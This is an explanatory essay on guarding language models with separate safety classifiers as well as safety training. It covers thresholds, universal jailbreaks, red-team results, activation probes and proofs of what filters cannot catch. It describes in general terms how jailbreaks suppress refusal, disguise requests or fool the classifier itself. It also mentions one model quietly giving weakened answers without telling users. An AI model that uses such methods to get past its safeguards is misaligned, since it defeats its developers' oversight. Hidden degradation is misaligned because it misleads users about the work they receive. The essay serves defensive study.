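# Why guard an AI model with separate classifiers as well as safety training

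## Safeguards inside the model and safeguards around it

A large language model writes text one small piece, or token, at a time, choosing each one according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. The same weights that help a student balance a chemical equation may also help somebody make a poison, and a company that sells access to the model will want to allow the first use and prevent the second. The company can train the model to refuse harmful requests, which changes the weights, or surround the model with other software that checks the text going in and out.

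Large developers use both safety training and separate classifiers. OpenAI's September 2026 account of preparing GPT-6 Astra for release describes layering trained refusals, safety classifiers and later detection of misuse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for Claude Fable 5, one of the company's most capable models, and calls it "defense in depth", a security engineering term for several imperfect barriers, each of which may catch what another misses. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company relies on isolation and monitoring while a model is in training, then relies more on the model's trained behaviour and system-level controls once the public can use it.

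So almost everyone at these companies can use both a well-trained model and a classifier. The question is why a model that already declines dangerous requests should also have a classifier around it, and what the classifier adds to justify using it.

### What each safeguard changes

Safety training acts on the main model, the one that writes the answers. In outline, the developer gives the model many requests, rates its responses, and adjusts the weights so that the better responses become more probable. The developer rates refusals and safe partial answers higher when a request is dangerous, and good answers higher when it is harmless. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra claims that the model handles unsafe requests more safely than the previous model and needlessly refuses fewer harmless ones. Safety training puts the tendency to refuse in the same weights the model uses for ordinary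 tasks such as chemistry homework, so an engineer who wants to change that tendency permanently has to change those weights.

A "helpful-only" model is one that has been trained to be helpful but not to refuse. Such models are useful for studying safeguards because they show what the main model would reveal without them. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used one as the standard of comparison in their tests and to write training examples for the classifiers.

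A safety classifier is an automated system, separate from the main model and usually smaller, that reads requests, answers or both and scores how likely the text is to be harmful. It does not change the main model's weights. Other software compares the score with a limit and allows or blocks the text. The developer trains the classifier on labelled examples, which in Anthropic's method come from a written list of rules. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives an example in which the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but prohibit help with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents.

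Blocking an answer with a classifier doesn't change the main model's ability to produce it. For example, Anthropic says that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. If the underlying model is the same, most of the difference between the two products must lie outside the model.

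### One request, step by step

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why the label on a bottle of bleach warns against mixing it with other cleaners. The chatbot is hosted, meaning that the model runs on the company's servers and the user only sends and receives text. The company controls everything that happens between the user's message and the reply.

Requests first pass through an input check. *PLLuM* (2025), a paper on a family of Polish language models, describes a simple version in which a guard sits between user and model as a proxy, and every request and response passes through it. For the input check, Sharma and colleagues trained a language model that receives the whole input, wrapped in a description of the task, and predicts a label for it. In *Safety Context Injection* (2026), a small guard model instead writes a short assessment, which a fixed rule reduces to "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial"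 plus a category of risk. If the check blocks a request, the main model need never receive it. According to *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safeguards in South-East Asian languages, the most common way to use a safeguard is to block the input and return a fixed refusal.

The bleach question should pass, and the main model then starts to write. Safety training takes effect here, since the model may decline on its own. Such a refusal is ordinary output, written by the main model like any other text. Software can distinguish it from a classifier block. Anthropic's guide for developers who build on Fable 5 describes a blocked call as one that technically succeeds but returns "refusal" as the reason for stopping.

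Sharma and colleagues built an output classifier that checks the answer as the model produces it. At every token, it predicts from the text so far how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the stream once that score passes the limit. Holding back the whole answer until the classifier had read it would be simpler, but chatbot users expect to see words appear as the model produces them. The system cannot take back what the user has already seen, so how the classifier is connected to the stream matters as much as the classifier itself. During the team's public test, an installation error let participants receive up to 128 further tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which made one report look for a while like a complete break of the system.

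Some answers look innocent until one knows the question, so a classifier that sees only the answer can miss them. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found that attackers could exploit this, and replaced the separate input and output checks with an exchange classifier. It first assesses the request alone, then scores the answer in batches as it grows, each time together with the conversation that led to it.

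How a system combines its checks also affects its errors. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a design for small models that organisations run on their own machines, counts an exchange as blocked if either the input or the output check prevents delivery. Under this rule, each further check can only add blocks, both correct and mistaken. Cunningham and colleagues' later system avoids some of the mistaken blocks by using a first check that uses little compute and passes suspicious exchanges to a better check instead of refusing them.

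The user usually receives the model's answer. If a check has fired, the user may instead receive a refusal or the result of a fallback, in which the system sends the blocked request to a less capable model. Fable 5 uses fallbacks, and the user sees a notice. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 in July 2026, blocked cybersecurity requests went to the older Claude Opus 4.8. By August, Anthropic was sending blocked biology requests to Opus 5, which is capable but offers less help to someone with bad intentions. Anthropic's support page states that the checks run on every request to Fable 5, and that so many dual-use biology questions (those useful for both legitimate and harmful ends) will fall back that the company does not recommend the model for professional biology research.

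Some systems try to produce a safe answer instead of blocking. *SEA-SafeguardBench* found that two such methods balanced safety and usefulness better than a fixed refusal. One adds a warning to the main model's instructions, and the other rewrites a harmful answer. The Polish guard can also ask for a corrected answer, check the new version and deliver it.

Fortune (2026) reported in June that Fable 5 also at first gave deliberately weakened answers to certain requests about developing advanced language models, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, the company apologised and moved these requests to the same visible fallback as the others, as the software developer Simon Willison recorded. The objection had some merit, because users who don't know that an answer has been weakened have no reason to suspect a mistake and rephrase,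 as they could after a refusal or a notice.

### Thresholds and errors

A classifier blocks requests that score at or above a limit called its threshold. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the bleach question scores 0.4 because a proper answer mentions toxic gas, while a carefully worded request for help purifying a restricted chemical scores 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, both pass, and the second is a false negative, a harmful request that gets through. With a threshold of 0.2, the system blocks both, and the bleach question is a false positive, a harmless request that gets blocked. No threshold gets both right, because the harmless request scores higher than the harmful one. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other, and only a classifier that scored the harmful request higher could reduce both.

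Developers therefore have to decide how much of one error they will tolerate. Sharma and colleagues first set several limits on false positives, such as an increase of no more than 0.5% in wrongly blocked requests on longer conversations from a public collection of real chatbot use. They then tried many combinations of thresholds for their input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attacks within those limits.

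*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) gives a small real example, in which a very small open model received 970 test prompts with and without an input filter. Without the filter, the model answered 527 of 720 harmful prompts; with it, 17. But the number of unanswered prompts among 250 harmless ones that resembled harmful ones rose from 3 to 27. A second arrangement, which let some doubtful prompts through and reviewed the answers instead, reduced that number to 10, but 40 harmful prompts were answered. These counts include the model's own refusals, so they are not quite the filter's own error rates. A large commercial model, which has had much more safety training, would probably produce different figures, but there should still be a trade-off between blocking harmful prompts and answering harmless ones.

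For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately accepted false positives by setting the classifiers to block a band of requests that it knew were probably harmless. It calls this band a safety margin and made it much wider than in any earlier launch, so a request has to look clearly safe to pass.

### Jailbreaks, narrow and universal

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a system to do what its safeguards should prevent. If somebody rewords the request about the restricted chemical until an answer comes back, that is a jailbreak, and in a system like the one above it has to defeat the main model's training as well as the checks on either side. (In automated tests by Sharma and colleagues, adding classifiers cut the success rate of such attempts from 86% to under 5%.)

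Most jailbreaks work for only one request or a few. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across a class of harmful requests. Sharma and colleagues also require it to get past the safeguards reliably on the vast majority of questions in a domain and to produce highly detailed, specific answers. They set this standard because they worry most about a non-expert who wants to carry out a long technical process. Such a person needs help at nearly every step and cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, so an occasional success is of limited use to them. In the team's public test, a jailbreak counted as universal only if it drew answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail that a helpful-only model gave.

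Testing for universal jailbreaks is sensible, but they are hard to achieve, and a system in which nobody has found one may still have a fair number of smaller leaks. Anthropic's later scheme for Fable 5 adds a bottom category for these, the minor jailbreak, which gets a request past the classifiers but only into the safety margin, where the content is probably harmless. The company placed the jailbreaks reported up to June 2026 in this category. The developer sets the margin, so it has some say in which bypasses count as minor.

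### Cases near the boundary

A trained refusal is inside the model and a small filter on another server is outside it, but the distinction is less clear for several safeguards in use.

A classifier can begin as a copy of the model it guards. Sharma and colleagues made their first prototype by further training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and used it to guard the original model. Such a classifier is still a safeguard outside the model, because it has its own weights after the extra training and changing them doesn't affect the model that writes the answers.

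An activation probe is harder to classify as inside or outside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A probe multiplies these numbers by learned coefficients, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. The coefficients are separate from the main model's weights, and fitting them doesn't change those weights, so a probe counts here as a separate classifier. But it depends on the main model to process the text. Cunningham and colleagues' production system, for example, guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a probe on that model's own activations, and the developers would have to fit the probe again for a different main model. OpenAI also added classifiers of this type for GPT-5.6.

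*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, run by Anthropic since June 2026, in which the model checks its own answer. After Claude has responded, the system appends a short instruction, and the same model writes a brief assessment of whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of request it is, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. The assessment is a separate call to the same, unchanged weights, so anything the weights get wrong about harm can affect both the answer and the assessment. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, with false positives at 1%. The 78% measures agreement with another automated judge, so it does not account for harm that both miss.

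Self-assessment also does not block anything. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes it as passive monitoring that leaves the decision to stop an answer to the existing real-time safeguards. The other after-the-fact analyses that Anthropic and OpenAI list among their layers don't block answers either. They can lead to a closed account or a better classifier, but only after the answer has gone out.

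### What people claim for classifiers, and against them

Supporters of separate classifiers argue that recognising harm is easier than refusing it under pressure, and that a developer can update a classifier quickly without retraining the main model. They also argue that keeping the two separate protects each from changes to the other, that people can inspect and audit written rules more easily than weights, and that a filter suits companies whose servers already handle every request. Critics argue that a classifier is often weaker than the model it guards and that it blocks legitimate work. They add that it protects nothing once anyone can download the weights, that other companies in the chain may be able to switch it off, and that the main model still has the dangerous capability.

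## Whether recognising harm is an easier task than refusing it

Arguments for a separate classifier usually start from the claim that its task is easier than the main model's. A chatbot's main model has to answer almost everybody well and refuse a few requests, while a classifier only has to tell harmful text from harmless text. If the claim is right, even a fairly small classifier should catch requests that the main model wrongly answers, but otherwise the classifier is one more model for an attacker to fool.

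The case for classifiers only requires that recognising harm be easier than refusing reliably when somebody is trying hard to get an answer. People often make the stronger claim that recognising harm is easy, but the weaker claim has much better evidence for it.

### Why the tasks might differ

Safety training and training for usefulness change the same weights, so improving one can worsen the other. Chrabąszcz, Wójcik and colleagues (2025), in *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but*, give a small example with Mistral-7B, an open model. They trained it further on a collection of safe and unsafe requests, about half of which contained jailbreaks. Its share of unsafe answers fell from 50% to 3%, but its score on a general knowledge exam also fell. As the team applied more of the change to the weights, safety gradually rose and exam performance gradually fell.

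Both the classifier and the main model have to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but only the main model also has to answer the harmless ones well. The classifier therefore doesn't have to preserve performance on exams. It does have to limit false positives, since a classifier that blocks everything is safe but useless. Calling its task "one binary job" therefore overstates how much easier it is than the main model's.

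The main model also has to refuse while it is writing, token by token, and a refusal is only one of the continuations it might produce. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, measured how probable the harmful continuations were. They gave 100 harmful requests to four small open models, built a tree of each model's most probable continuations, and added up the probability of the branches that an automated judge labelled harmful. All four models refused every request when the software always took the most probable token, so an ordinary test would have given them the same perfect score. But the probability of a harmful continuation was 0.004 for two of the models and 0.211 for a version of Mistral-7B.

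A classifier can judge harmful words after they have been written, however improbable they were. In a live chat it can't wait for the whole answer, so the output classifier that Sharma and colleagues built estimates at every token how likely the whole answer is to be harmful. Training penalised the gap between each estimate and the correct label for the whole answer (1 if harmful, 0 if not). The early estimates are guesses about text that the model hasn't written yet, but by the end the classifier has nearly the whole answer to judge. As training went on, the team gradually replaced each estimate with the highest one so far, because a system can't take back a decision to cut off an answer.

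The last difference is that developers train the main model to do what users ask, while a classifier should only judge the request. A jailbreak is a kind of request, so it exploits the main model's training. But many classifiers are language models that were first trained to follow instructions, so how well they resist depends on what the developer did next. Sharma and colleagues compared classifiers fine-tuned (trained further for this one task) from the small Claude 3.5 Haiku with the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they only instructed to act as a classifier. The fine-tuned classifiers stopped more jailbreaks, refused fewer ordinary requests and cost less to run. Training for the single task seems to have mattered more here than general ability.

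### The conditions an attacker has to meet together

Suppose a system has an input classifier, a safety-trained main model and an output classifier. A successful attack then has to meet four conditions:

- C: the main model complies.
- I: the input score stays below its threshold.
- O: the output score stays below its threshold.
- U: the answer is still correct and detailed enough to use.

The probability that an attack meets all of them is

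P(success) = P(C) × P(I | C) × P(O | C, I) × P(U | C, I, O)

where the bar means "given that". This is true of any four events and assumes nothing about the safeguards. If the conditions are independent, so that meeting one tells us nothing about the others, each conditional probability equals the plain one. With invented values of 50% for C, 20% for I, 20% for O and 50% for U, an attack succeeds 1% of the time. If the conditions overlap as much as they can, so that any attack that passes the input classifier meets all the others too, it succeeds 20% of the time. The safeguards have the same individual failure rates in both cases, and the protection differs by a factor of twenty.

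The developer needs to know how often an attack that has beaten one safeguard also beats the next, not just how many safeguards there are. That rate depends on the particular safeguards and attackers.

Meeting one of the conditions may make the others harder to meet. Disguising a request to get a low input score may make it harder for the main model to work out what to do, and a disguised answer may be worse. Anthropic tested this with GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and found that some jailbreaks cut the main model's score from 74% to as low as 32%. That loss is serious for an attacker who can't tell which answers are wrong. However, it varied between jailbreaks, and the company expects attackers to find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

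The usefulness condition matters most for long processes. Sharma and colleagues sketched a model in which an attacker needs help with many steps and has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each, a figure based on their most successful tester. If we ignore partial answers, the chance of ten detailed answers in a row is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The team offers this calculation only as an illustration, and it assumes that the steps are independent. A universal jailbreak would violate that assumption, because a method that works at the first step would probably work at the others.

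### From 86% to 4.4%

We can put real numbers into the formula using Anthropic's first published evaluation of Constitutional Classifiers. In the automated part, Sharma and colleagues guarded a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with input and output classifiers made from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote ten questions about chemical weapons and generated many jailbreak attempts for each, using published techniques, techniques from internal testing and text transformations. They discarded attempts that failed even on a helpful-only model. The final test had 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data.

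With safety training alone, 86% of attempts succeeded. With the classifiers added, 4.4% did, according to Anthropic's later and more exact figure. A classifier can only block answers, so any attempt that beat the whole system should also have beaten the main model alone. This gives

P(beats the classifiers | beats safety training) = 0.044 / 0.86 ≈ 0.051

or about one attempt in twenty. If the same attacks had fooled both safeguards, the result would have been close to 100%, so this is good evidence that the classifiers were not simply repeating the main model's mistakes.

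It doesn't show that the safeguards are independent. They would be independent only if the classifiers missed the same share of the attempts that the main model refused as of the attempts it answered. We can't work this out from the two percentages. It would also be hard to measure for the output classifier, because when the main model refuses, there is no harmful answer for the classifier to miss.

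The figure of one in twenty also belongs to this set of attempts and could be quite different for another. By discarding attempts that failed on a helpful-only model, the team raised the 86%. Tuning the thresholds on their own jailbreak dataset may also have flattered the 4.4%. Above all, the attempts were fixed in advance. Some of them did target systems with classifiers, but nobody was adjusting them in response to what these classifiers blocked. A real attacker doesn't draw at random from a list and accept a 95% failure rate. If 4.4% of 5,681 attempts succeeded, that is about 250 successes, and an attacker who finds one can use it again. (It would be of limited use, since no single technique got answers to all ten questions.)

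### Thousands of hours of human testing

Sharma and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which people could adapt their attacks. They invited 405 participants to attack an earlier prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). The participants knew how the system was built and could resubmit after learning which of their answers had passed.

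None of the participants' 113 reports met the standard for a universal jailbreak, although nine answered more than six of the ten questions. When the team raised the required detail from half of what the helpful-only model gave to the full amount, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

This is an impressive result, but it comes from a different system from the one in the automated test, as the table shows.

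| | Prototype | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers made from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Test | About 4,720 hours of human attacks | 5,681 automated attempts |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Success fell from 86% to 4.4% |
| Refusals on Claude.ai | About 44% of traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |

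The classifiers that withstood human attackers refused nearly half of ordinary traffic. The updated version refused little of it, but had faced only automated attacks and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The resistance to human attackers and the low refusal rate therefore should not be credited to one system. In a later summary, Anthropic reported that a bug bounty on the first-generation classifiers produced one universal jailbreak.

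Sharma and colleagues then replayed a sample of the participants' prompts with different safeguards in place. A helpful-only model gave a sufficiently detailed answer to about 16% of them. Safety training reduced this only to about 14%, an input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the output classifier brought it down to 0.5%.

The 16% comes from a model that never refuses. The team thinks it is low because participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards, so even full cooperation often failed to produce what they had originally wanted and didn't meet the usefulness condition. About one in seven of the prompts that beat safety training got past the input classifier (2/14), and one in four of those also got past the output classifier (0.5/2). The output classifier may have faced a harder set, since the input classifier had already removed the easier prompts,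 but we can't be sure without a result for the output classifier alone.

This evidence does not cleanly compare recognising harm with refusing it, because the classifiers were trained on a lot of data about one narrow subject, including many generated attacks, while the main model's safety training had to cover everything. Sharma and colleagues also trained the main model on successful attacks, but the improvement did not carry over reliably, for example from ordinary text to code. These experiments were preliminary, and a better training method might have worked better.

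### Harm and refusal as separate signals in the model

It is fairer to compare the two tasks on the same model, as Chrabąszcz and colleagues did with the original Mistral-7B. When they asked it whether prompts were unsafe, it flagged 84% of the unsafe ones in their test set. When they asked it to answer the prompts, about half of its answers were unsafe. If both figures cover the same prompts, the model both flagged and unsafely answered at least about 34% of them, since the 16% it didn't flag can account for only part of the unsafe half.

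Llama Guard, which Meta built specifically as a safety classifier, flagged only 56% of the same prompts. So Chrabąszcz and colleagues' result supports asking about safety as a separate question, but it doesn't show that a specialised classifier will always answer it better. The false positive rates (about 2% for Mistral and 1% for Llama Guard) are less reassuring than they look, because the harmless prompts were exam questions, which hardly resemble harmful requests.

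Several papers from 2026 looked for the reason in the model's activations. The usual method is to average the activations for a set of harmful prompts, do the same for a set of harmless ones, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is a direction, a list of numbers that points from "harmless" towards "harmful" in the space of activations. Researchers can then score a new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction. The same method gives a direction for refusal.

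In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculated the harmfulness and refusal directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, working mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In the later layers, the two directions were nearly at right angles, so a prompt could score high on one and low on the other. The team then examined three kinds of successful jailbreak. One kind lowered the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal in place, which fits the argument for classifiers well. Another lowered the harmfulness signal instead, and the third lowered both.

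That is a problem for any check that reads only the request, because some attacks left little sign of harm there. But when Chua and colleagues measured the signals over the first 32 tokens of the answer, the harmfulness signal had returned. It was strong for two of the three kinds of attack and moderate for the one that had lowered both signals. The refusal signal often returned as well, but too late to change an answer the model had already begun. An outside check can stop an answer at any point, without having to change what the model writes next.

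A similar gap appears when nobody is attacking. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three open models in 23 languages. On average the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in languages with plenty of text online, such as English and German, but 43.9% in languages with little, such as Swahili and Khmer. A harmfulness direction calculated from the well-resourced languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in nearly all the languages with little text online, so a failure to recognise harm doesn't seem to explain the lower refusal rate. The AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, was mostly above 0.85, where guessing would give 0.5.

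The scores had shifted downwards, however, so a threshold that suited English could be wrong for Swahili. An activation probe with the wrong threshold can fail even when the model contains the information it needs. Aziz and colleagues found that one or two examples of each kind in the new language were often enough to improve the threshold.

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, traced the failure to attention heads, small parts of the model that move information between positions in the text. From roughly 10,000 attempts, they kept the cases in which the model refused a plain request but answered the jailbroken version, 378 for Llama-2-7B and 176 for Llama-3-8B. The attacks suppressed certain heads in the early layers, while others in the middle layers stayed active or became more active. Intervening on eight of the early heads raised the rate of harmful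 answers to prompts without a jailbreak from 0% to over 95%.

Yin and colleagues tracked a refusal direction that persisted even when refusal failed. Chua and colleagues' measurements suggest an explanation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are closest together around layer 12, the same layer where Yin and colleagues calculated their direction for the closely related Llama-3-8B. At that layer, the refusal direction may largely represent recognition of harm.

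The highest scores, from *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026), need the most careful interpretation. Across four small models, a probe's average harm scores were between 0.91 and 0.98 for requests that the models answered under attack, about the same as for requests they refused. But this attack could not have lowered the scores, because the probe read the model's activations at a point that the attack doesn't affect. The probe had also learned the style of one dataset. Its average score fell to 0.49 on unsafe prompts with different wording. When Kwon trained it on more varied examples, false positives on harmless but alarming prompts rose from 12% to 64%.

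Together, these papers make it quite likely that open models often contain usable information about harm while they give harmful answers. But most of the models tested have between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than current commercial models, and the harmless prompts were often easy to tell apart from the harmful ones. The evidence also applies most directly to activation probes, which read this information from the model's activations. A separate text classifier has no access to those activations and has to recognise harm independently.

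### Classifiers that failed

A simple task does not by itself make a system robust. Image classifiers only label pictures and take no instructions, yet researchers showed more than a decade ago that changes too small for a person to notice could make them mislabel a picture. Training on altered pictures helped, but no method has made image classifiers as reliable under attack as they are on ordinary pictures.

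The comparison isn't exact. Attackers in that research often had full access to the classifier, and the altered picture only had to fool it. Someone attacking a hosted chatbot usually sees no scores, and needs text that passes the checks and is still useful to them. These differences make the attack harder, but they come from how the company runs the system and from the attacker having to meet both requirements at once. They would help the defender just as much if recognising harm were difficult.

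Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, tested whether jailbreaks are easier to prevent when the only goal is to stop language models from helping anyone make a bomb. They counted an answer as harmful only if it gave practical details well beyond what Wikipedia contains. They tested ordinary safety training, extra training on thousands of known attacks, five existing classifiers and a classifier of their own. Each defence failed against at least one kind of attack.

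For each kind of attack, Wang and colleagues lowered the classifier's threshold until it blocked every successful jailbreak, then measured what share of harmless requests it would also block. They considered the classifier broken if this was more than 5%. All five existing classifiers did well against 321 known jailbreaks, but all five failed against an attack designed to mislead the classifier itself. To block that attack, they would have had to refuse at least 30% of harmless requests. The classifier built on GPT-4o, the strongest of the underlying models, had resisted the other attacks tried on it, but would have had to refuse every harmless request to block this one. Wang and colleagues think its greater ability made it vulnerable in a new way. The premise that classifiers don't follow an attacker's instructions was false for these five.

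Their own classifier read the request and answer together and worked through a checklist before giving a verdict. It did better than the others on most attacks. Volunteers made more than 3,000 attempts to beat it and found six that worked, which the team used to improve it. It still consistently failed on one of the 321 known jailbreaks. Because it answers only yes or no and has no threshold to lower, that failure gives it the worst possible score in the results table. The score makes it look much worse than it was.

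Sharma and colleagues published their more encouraging results a month later, and three people worked on both papers. The results are compatible because the papers used different standards. Wang and colleagues counted a defence as broken if one kind of attack succeeded, while Sharma and colleagues looked for a single method that worked on all ten questions. The attackers in the bomb study also had more help than a member of the public would have, including the classifiers' prompts and the probabilities behind their classifications. I don't expect any current classifier to meet the stricter standard.

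Defences that hold up against fixed attacks often break once the attacker adapts, as Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) note in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*. This is also true of published classifiers.

### Teaching the main model to refuse more consistently

The claim also depends on how hard refusing is, and newer training methods suggest that developers can make the main model much better at it. Jailbreaks often get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse by wrapping the request in extra material. Consistency training teaches the model to respond to the wrapped request as it would to the plain one.

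*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested two forms of this on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and several smaller models. One form trains the model to produce the same words in both cases, and the other trains it to have similar activations. Matching the words reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9% on ClearHarm, a collection of harmful requests. That leaves about 4% as many successful attacks as before, close to the figure for Anthropic's classifiers. The result shows that a developer can get a reduction of that size by changing the weights. It doesn't show that the two methods are equally good, because the tests used different models, questions and attacks, and some of the jailbreak types had appeared in training.

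Even with this improvement, the models still had the familiar trade-off between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests. Attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time against the model trained to match words, which answered 75.5% of harmless requests. For the model trained to match activations, the figures were 38.1% and 88.3%. Each figure is an average over two test sets. Irpan and colleagues chose harmless requests that looked harmful, so ordinary users would meet far fewer refusals, and they expect that adding such requests to the training would help.

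Han and colleagues changed the method so that the model learns from answers it writes during training instead of from a fixed set of examples. They tested it against an adaptive attacker, a second language model trained separately against each target. Their models resisted about 99% of attacks on 100 harmful requests kept out of training. It's hard to tell how much this improves on the older method, which resisted 87% of attacks according to the abstract but was broken on 87% of requests according to the introduction. The models were fairly small, with 4 to 20 billion parameters. Still, 99% against an adaptive attacker is better than many people would have expected from training alone.

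Chua and colleagues trained models so that the harmfulness and refusal signals rise together, in both the request and the answer. This cut the average success rate of attacks by a factor of about 4.7 on each of their two main models, and they report no increase in refusals of harmless requests.

These methods weaken the idea that refusing is inherently hard. Part of the gap between recognising harm and refusing it seems to come from how developers have trained their models so far, and it may shrink. But the methods teach a model to act on harm it can already recognise, so they rely on the same observation as the argument for classifiers. Consistency training only works if the model already refuses the plain request, and Chua and colleagues' method connects refusal to a harm signal the model already has.

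A better main model doesn't make the classifiers redundant. If training reduced successful attacks to 6%, and one in twenty of those still got past the classifiers, only 0.3% would succeed overall. But the attacks that still work after better training may be the ones that classifiers also tend to miss, in which case the one-in-twenty share would rise as the main model improved. Developers would have to measure that share again after each change to either safeguard.

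### What remains of the claim

The strong version of the claim, that classifiers are robust because classification is simple, is wrong. Image classifiers and the bomb study are both evidence against it, and so is Anthropic's prototype, which refused 44% of traffic.

A more modest version of the claim that recognising harm is easier than refusing it does hold up. Models often give harmful answers to requests that they would label harmful if asked, and a separate classifier that only checks for harm can stop most attacks that weren't designed to beat it. Attackers who do design for it must satisfy several conditions with one piece of text, which can make the answer much less useful to them. How much the classifier protects depends on whether it can interpret everything the main model can, and one that needs little enough compute to run on every request may not.

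## When the classifier is weaker than the model it guards

A safety classifier adds to the cost of every request it checks, and nearly all requests are harmless. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) points out that checking them all with a model as capable as the main one could double the cost. Developers therefore usually guard a large model with a smaller one. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng et al., 2025) compared four sizes of classifier from one family of Anthropic models, with running costs ranging from 0.6% to 25% of the largest model's.

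Small classifiers can do well at a task they were trained for, as Anthropic's fine-tuned ones did. But they may misjudge requests they aren't capable enough to understand.

### What the mismatch is

There is a mismatch when the main model can understand a request, or produce an answer, whose meaning the classifier can't recover from the text it receives. Suppose the main model reads Khmer well and the classifier hardly reads it at all. The main model can explain in Khmer why nobody should mix bleach with other cleaners, and the classifier can't tell the explanation from a recipe for poison. (Web firewalls have a similar problem when they read a message differently from the application behind them.)

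When a classifier can't recover a text's meaning, it gives harmless and harmful texts much the same scores, so no threshold separates them. More training examples or a different threshold may correct an ordinary mistake, in which the classifier recovers the meaning but scores the text wrongly.

The developer can still block text that the classifier recognises as unreadable. For example, the training rules in the cost study by Cunningham and colleagues prohibited teaching the main model new ciphers. Under such a rule, the classifier only has to detect that text is disguised, which is much easier than decoding it. But blocking unreadable text would also block harmless Khmer if the classifier couldn't read Khmer, and it doesn't help against a disguise that looks like ordinary text.

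Lack of context can also cause a mismatch between the classifier and the model it guards. A classifier that is given only the answer, or one conversation out of twenty, may miss what the text is for. Using a larger classifier fixes a lack of ability, but it doesn't supply the missing context.

### What the theorems prove

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gave an early theoretical argument that no filter can reliably judge text by its meaning. A rule about wording, such as a list of banned words, is easy to check exactly, but a rule about meaning, such as "no malicious programs", is not. The paper shows why with Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. The theorem covers any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack, such as sending a user's files to a stranger. It states that no single procedure can correctly determine,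 for every possible program, whether the program has that property, so the problem is called undecidable. Language models read and write programs, so a filter that judges programs by their behaviour faces the same limit.

Rice's theorem assumes an idealised computer with unlimited memory and a classifier that must judge every program correctly. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which are finite, but they note that detecting malicious software is hard in practice too. The theorem limits classifiers of any size, not just weak ones, and it limits the main model's own judgement just as much, so it gives no reason to prefer safety training.

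Glukhov and colleagues' second result does hold for texts of limited length. It assumes that the filter sees only the answer, that the main model can follow any instruction about how to express itself, and that the user may know a way to interpret the answer that the filter doesn't. Any permitted text could then carry a forbidden meaning, so a filter that must never let a forbidden meaning through has to block everything. They note that this result doesn't cover a filter that also reads the request, though undecidability would still apply to it.

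Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, come closer to the mismatch, because their main theorem depends on the filter having fewer resources than the model. It makes four assumptions:

- The filter has no access to the main model's weights or activations while in use, although its developers may query the model when they train it.
- The filter runs significantly faster than the main model.
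- Harmless prompts are varied, and the filter must accept them with high probability.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic methods for sealing a message quickly so that opening it takes a set amount of computation, which extra computers working in parallel can't shorten. Cryptographers have good candidates, but their security rests on unproven assumptions.

Under these assumptions, there is a main model and a source of harmful prompts for which no such filter can tell the harmful prompts from harmless ones. In symbols,

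P(filter accepts | harmful) ≈ P(filter accepts | harmless)

so a filter that accepts 99% of the harmless prompts also accepts about 99% of the harmful ones. Training it better wouldn't help.

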